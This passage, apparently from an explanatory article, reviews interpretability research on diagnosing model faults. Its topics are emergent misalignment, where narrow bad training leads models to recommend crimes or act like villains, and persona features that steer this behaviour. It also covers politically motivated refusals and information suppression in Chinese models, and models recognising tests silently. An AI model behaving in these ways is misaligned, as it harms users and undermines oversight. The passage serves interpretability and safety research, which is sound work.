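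The missing links also made the predictor more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. With the NLA, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

This may be why the same kinds of tools do better on planted flaws. A taboo model's secret word stands out because it has nothing to do with the conversation. The cause of Gemma's mistake was in the prompt, along with dozens of other things that could have caused it, so a list of the concepts Gemma represents can't show which one was responsible.

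### How far does the negative result go?

The predictor could only read activations. The researchers excluded steering the model and copying activations from one run into another (activation patching), because either would have come close to performing the experiment whose result the predictor had to predict. The study therefore doesn't test these methods, which are among the main advantages of having the weights.

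Predicting what an edit will do is also only a stand-in for explaining a behavior. These questions don't require an SAE, since anyone who can run Gemma can rename the parameters and count the errors. Interpretability tools would be most valuable where no clean edit exists, such as in deciding whether a model behaved well because it recognized a test without saying so. They might do better there, but it's hard to see why anyone should trust a tool on a question whose answer nobody can check when it can't identify the cause of a simple coding mistake.

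*Would this change your answer?* also questions the defense that the tools suggest hypotheses for people to test, at least for single odd behaviors. The researchers gave two older Claude models, which couldn't have read about the results, descriptions of four behaviors that Anthropic had investigated with NLAs, including Claude's replies in Russian. For the Russian replies, Opus 4.1's first three guesses included the published explanation in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5's did in six of ten. NLAs could still help people scan many transcripts for problems that nobody has noticed.

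Another option is to ask the model itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on thousands of claims about its own behavior, and it became about as good as Opus 4.8 at predicting how edits would change Qwen's answers. A Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen did just as well, so there was no sign that Qwen had special insight into itself.

### A correlated feature and a demonstrated cause

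A feature that is active whenever a model misbehaves may not cause the misbehavior. To find out, researchers change the feature and see whether the behavior changes. Strengthening it in a well-behaved model tests whether it can produce the misbehavior. Weakening it in the misbehaving model tests whether the misbehavior depends on it there, which is more relevant to investigating a real fault. Both experiments need a comparison with random features, because any large change to the activations can disturb a model. Researchers also need to check that the answers stay coherent, because a model that writes gibberish also stops giving bad advice.

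In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to study a fault that wasn't planted. They asked two small models whether the author of a story about a moral conflict was in the wrong. When the user suggested that the author was, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.6% for Google's Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers found explicit mentions of the suggestion in only 4 of 500 responses from Gemma and 113 of 500 from the distilled model.

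They then fixed the text of a response, ran it with and without the suggestion, and compared the probabilities of each next word. They trained a small network to edit the activations so that one version's probabilities moved toward the other's. Its most important edits were often at the words of the question and at filler such as spaces, line breaks and punctuation. This gave only a hypothesis about where the original models carried the suggestion's influence, so they tested it by copying activations at those tokens between runs. The copied activations carried a substantial part of the influence.

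This is real evidence about what happens inside the models, and someone reading the responses would have been unlikely to guess it. But Im and colleagues already knew the cause, because they had added the suggestion themselves. They found where its influence travels, which is useful to someone who already suspects a particular cause.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious in general. For example, it might recommend crimes to someone who needs money. This effect, called emergent misalignment, falls between a planted flaw and a natural one, because researchers chose the bad training data but did not ask for the wider misbehavior.

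Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They already knew about the behavior and had 44 prompts that brought it out. Using an SAE with 2.1 million features, they compared the model's activations before and after training on bad advice. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o, and ten stood out for making the model misbehave.

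The strongest feature, called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed their misbehavior, so it passes both causal tests. The proposed explanation is that GPT-4o had learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and acting like one made the bad advice easier to produce.

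OpenAI also looked at features whose activity had fallen. Its *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) reported that restoring a single feature related to the assistant's usual helpful manner brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models tested. Weakening features of this kind in ordinary GPT-4o often did little to make it misbehave, so restoring a feature can correct misalignment even when losing that feature isn't enough to cause it.

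There is some evidence that the toxic persona feature could have given an early warning of the misbehavior. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. It was also among the 100 features whose activity rose most when Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used only the training examples, without the test prompts. But they already knew that the feature mattered, and someone who didn't would have had to pick it out of the list. They also describe their case as relatively easy, with a known behavior, an automatic grader and a brief period of extra training to examine.

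### Outsiders repeat the experiment

OpenAI trained its SAE on part of GPT-4o's original training data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, had to make do with public SAEs for four Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The group, at the University of Bonn, trained one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice about the same subject. For each feature $i$, they computed

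$$\Delta_i = \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{bad}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{good}},$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ is the feature's average activity over the 44 prompts. Comparing the two copies removes most changes that come from simply training on medical text.

Most of the features with the largest changes had no obvious connection to misalignment. The researchers read the features' descriptions and chose about 30 per model to steer with, favoring subjects such as manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreaks. Only 20% of these caused misalignment. The size of a feature's change, $\Delta_i$, did not predict whether steering with it would cause misalignment.

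However, strengthening the best feature in a well-behaved Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice. In the other three models, the selected features produced average misalignment rates of 2% to 5% at their best strengths, while features drawn at random from the same lists stayed at or below 0.2%. The misbehavior is therefore unlikely to be a side effect of steering in general.

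Weakening features in the misaligned models gave less consistent results. Weakening one Gemma 2 feature about megalomania reduced misalignment to about 1%. But weakening the features that were best at causing misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen failed to remove it across all three subjects. Those features can produce misaligned answers, but the training must have produced at least some of the models' misaligned answers in another way.

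Vetter and colleagues also tried to trace the features back to training text. They had no access to any of the models' training data, so they searched a million documents from an open collection of web pages. The features were most active on stories about villains, domination and abuse, and on sarcastic opinion pieces. Training on cleaned-up versions of such documents did not reliably cause misalignment. In Gemma 3, it raised the misalignment rate to 4.6% at most, and nearly a third of the answers were then incoherent.

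Training Gemma 3 on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents raised its rate to 10.4%, with far less incoherence. Questions and answers based on random documents raised it to 4.0%. So the subject and the form of the text both matter.

### Why a direction may not be the whole cause

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found their direction in Qwen2.5-32B without an SAE, by taking the difference of means between misaligned and aligned answers. They too started from a known behavior. Removing the direction from a model trained on bad medical advice cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. Adding it to a related model without the harmful training raised them to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The direction is therefore a cause of the misbehavior, but removing it left about half of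 the misaligned answers.

Its role also depended on how the model was trained. Training Qwen on insecure code with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, made 3.4% of its answers misaligned. Updating all the weights on the same data made only 0.3% misaligned. The researchers suggest that training that can change the model only a little brings out a villainous character the model has already learned, while less restricted training can teach it to write insecure code as a separate skill.

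The most surprising result came from steering the model away from the direction while training all its weights on bad medical advice. If the direction alone caused misalignment, this should have prevented it. Instead, misalignment rose from about 19% to 28%, and in a smaller Qwen model from about 24% to 50%. Random directions did not have this effect. Perhaps the models learned to compensate for the steering. Whatever the reason, an outsider who has suppressed a feature only in a finished model shouldn't promise a developer that suppressing it during training will work.

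### Refusals on Chinese political topics

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen often repeat the Chinese government's position on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, or refuse to discuss them. Their developers may have deliberately trained them to do this, but no experimenter planted the behavior for a test.

Several studies of R1 examine only the text it produces. *R1dacted* (2025) took 10,030 prompts that R1 tends to censor and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built from, which refused only 12.9% of them outright. R1's later training may have increased the refusals, but the prompts were chosen because R1 censors them, so almost any other model would look more open. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's reasoning with its final answers on 99 censored topics and found more of the sensitive keywords in the reasoning for nearly all of them. R1 evidently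 recognizes these subjects and then leaves material out of its answers, although its reasoning is usually longer than its answers, which may explain some of the difference.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) gives an example of a misleading correlation. The 70-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 often ended its reasoning as soon as it began, and this was strongly associated with certain kinds of refusal. But when the researchers forced the model to skip its reasoning, it refused only 3 of 100 queries. Skipping the reasoning made refusal somewhat more likely, but it was clearly not the main cause.

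Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found a feature that does control the behavior in Qwen3-8B. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models. Theirs reserves some features for each model and lets both use the rest. If $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the reserved features and $f_S$ the shared ones, training minimizes

$$\lVert x^A - \hat{x}^A(f_A, f_S)\rVert^2 + \lVert x^B - \hat{x}^B(f_B, f_S)\rVert^2,$$

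plus a term to prevent dead features. The reserved features should then capture what one model represents differently from the other, such as Qwen's handling of Chinese politics compared with Llama's.

One of Qwen's reserved features was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made Qwen write something like propaganda, and weakening the feature made it answer more truthfully. The pattern held over 30 prompts, and steering Llama with a translated version of the feature had almost no effect. The feature also reappeared in all five crosscoders that the researchers trained for this pair of models.

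Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected to find something like this because of earlier work on censorship, so the behavior was known before the feature was found. But the crosscoder didn't need examples of refusals, which makes this a better demonstration of discovery than the search for the toxic persona. The researchers make no claim about whether deliberate training or the general training data produced the feature.

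They found a similar feature in a distilled version of R1 based on Qwen3-8B. The feature could have come from Qwen, so the result is weak evidence about the full R1.

Their best example of an unexpected discovery is in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The crosscoder found a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference that Jiralerspong and Bricken had not known about. They then tested its causal effect. Strengthening the feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Weakening it stopped genuine copyright refusals, although the model then mostly made up the text it was supposed to recite. OpenAI presumably trained this behavior on purpose, so the discovery is of an undocumented rule rather than a malfunction.

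Many other features looked just as convincing but failed when the researchers tested them. A feature for Falun Gong in Qwen and one for conflicts with Native Americans in Llama were easy to understand from the texts that activated them, but steering with them had no consistent effect. Most of the reserved features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. The researchers recommend using the crosscoder to list candidate features, then testing each one.

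Goodfire's SAEs would allow a similar test on the full R1, but in the work it published with them, Goodfire did not use them to diagnose a fault. An outsider could compare R1's features on questions about Tiananmen Square with its features on similar questions about other countries, weaken the features that differ most, and see whether R1 starts to answer. The SAEs may not have the right features, because Goodfire trained them on reasoning and mathematics. In that case, it would be better to start by collecting R1's activations on political questions and either training a new SAE on them or just subtracting the averages as Drake and Eberstadt did.
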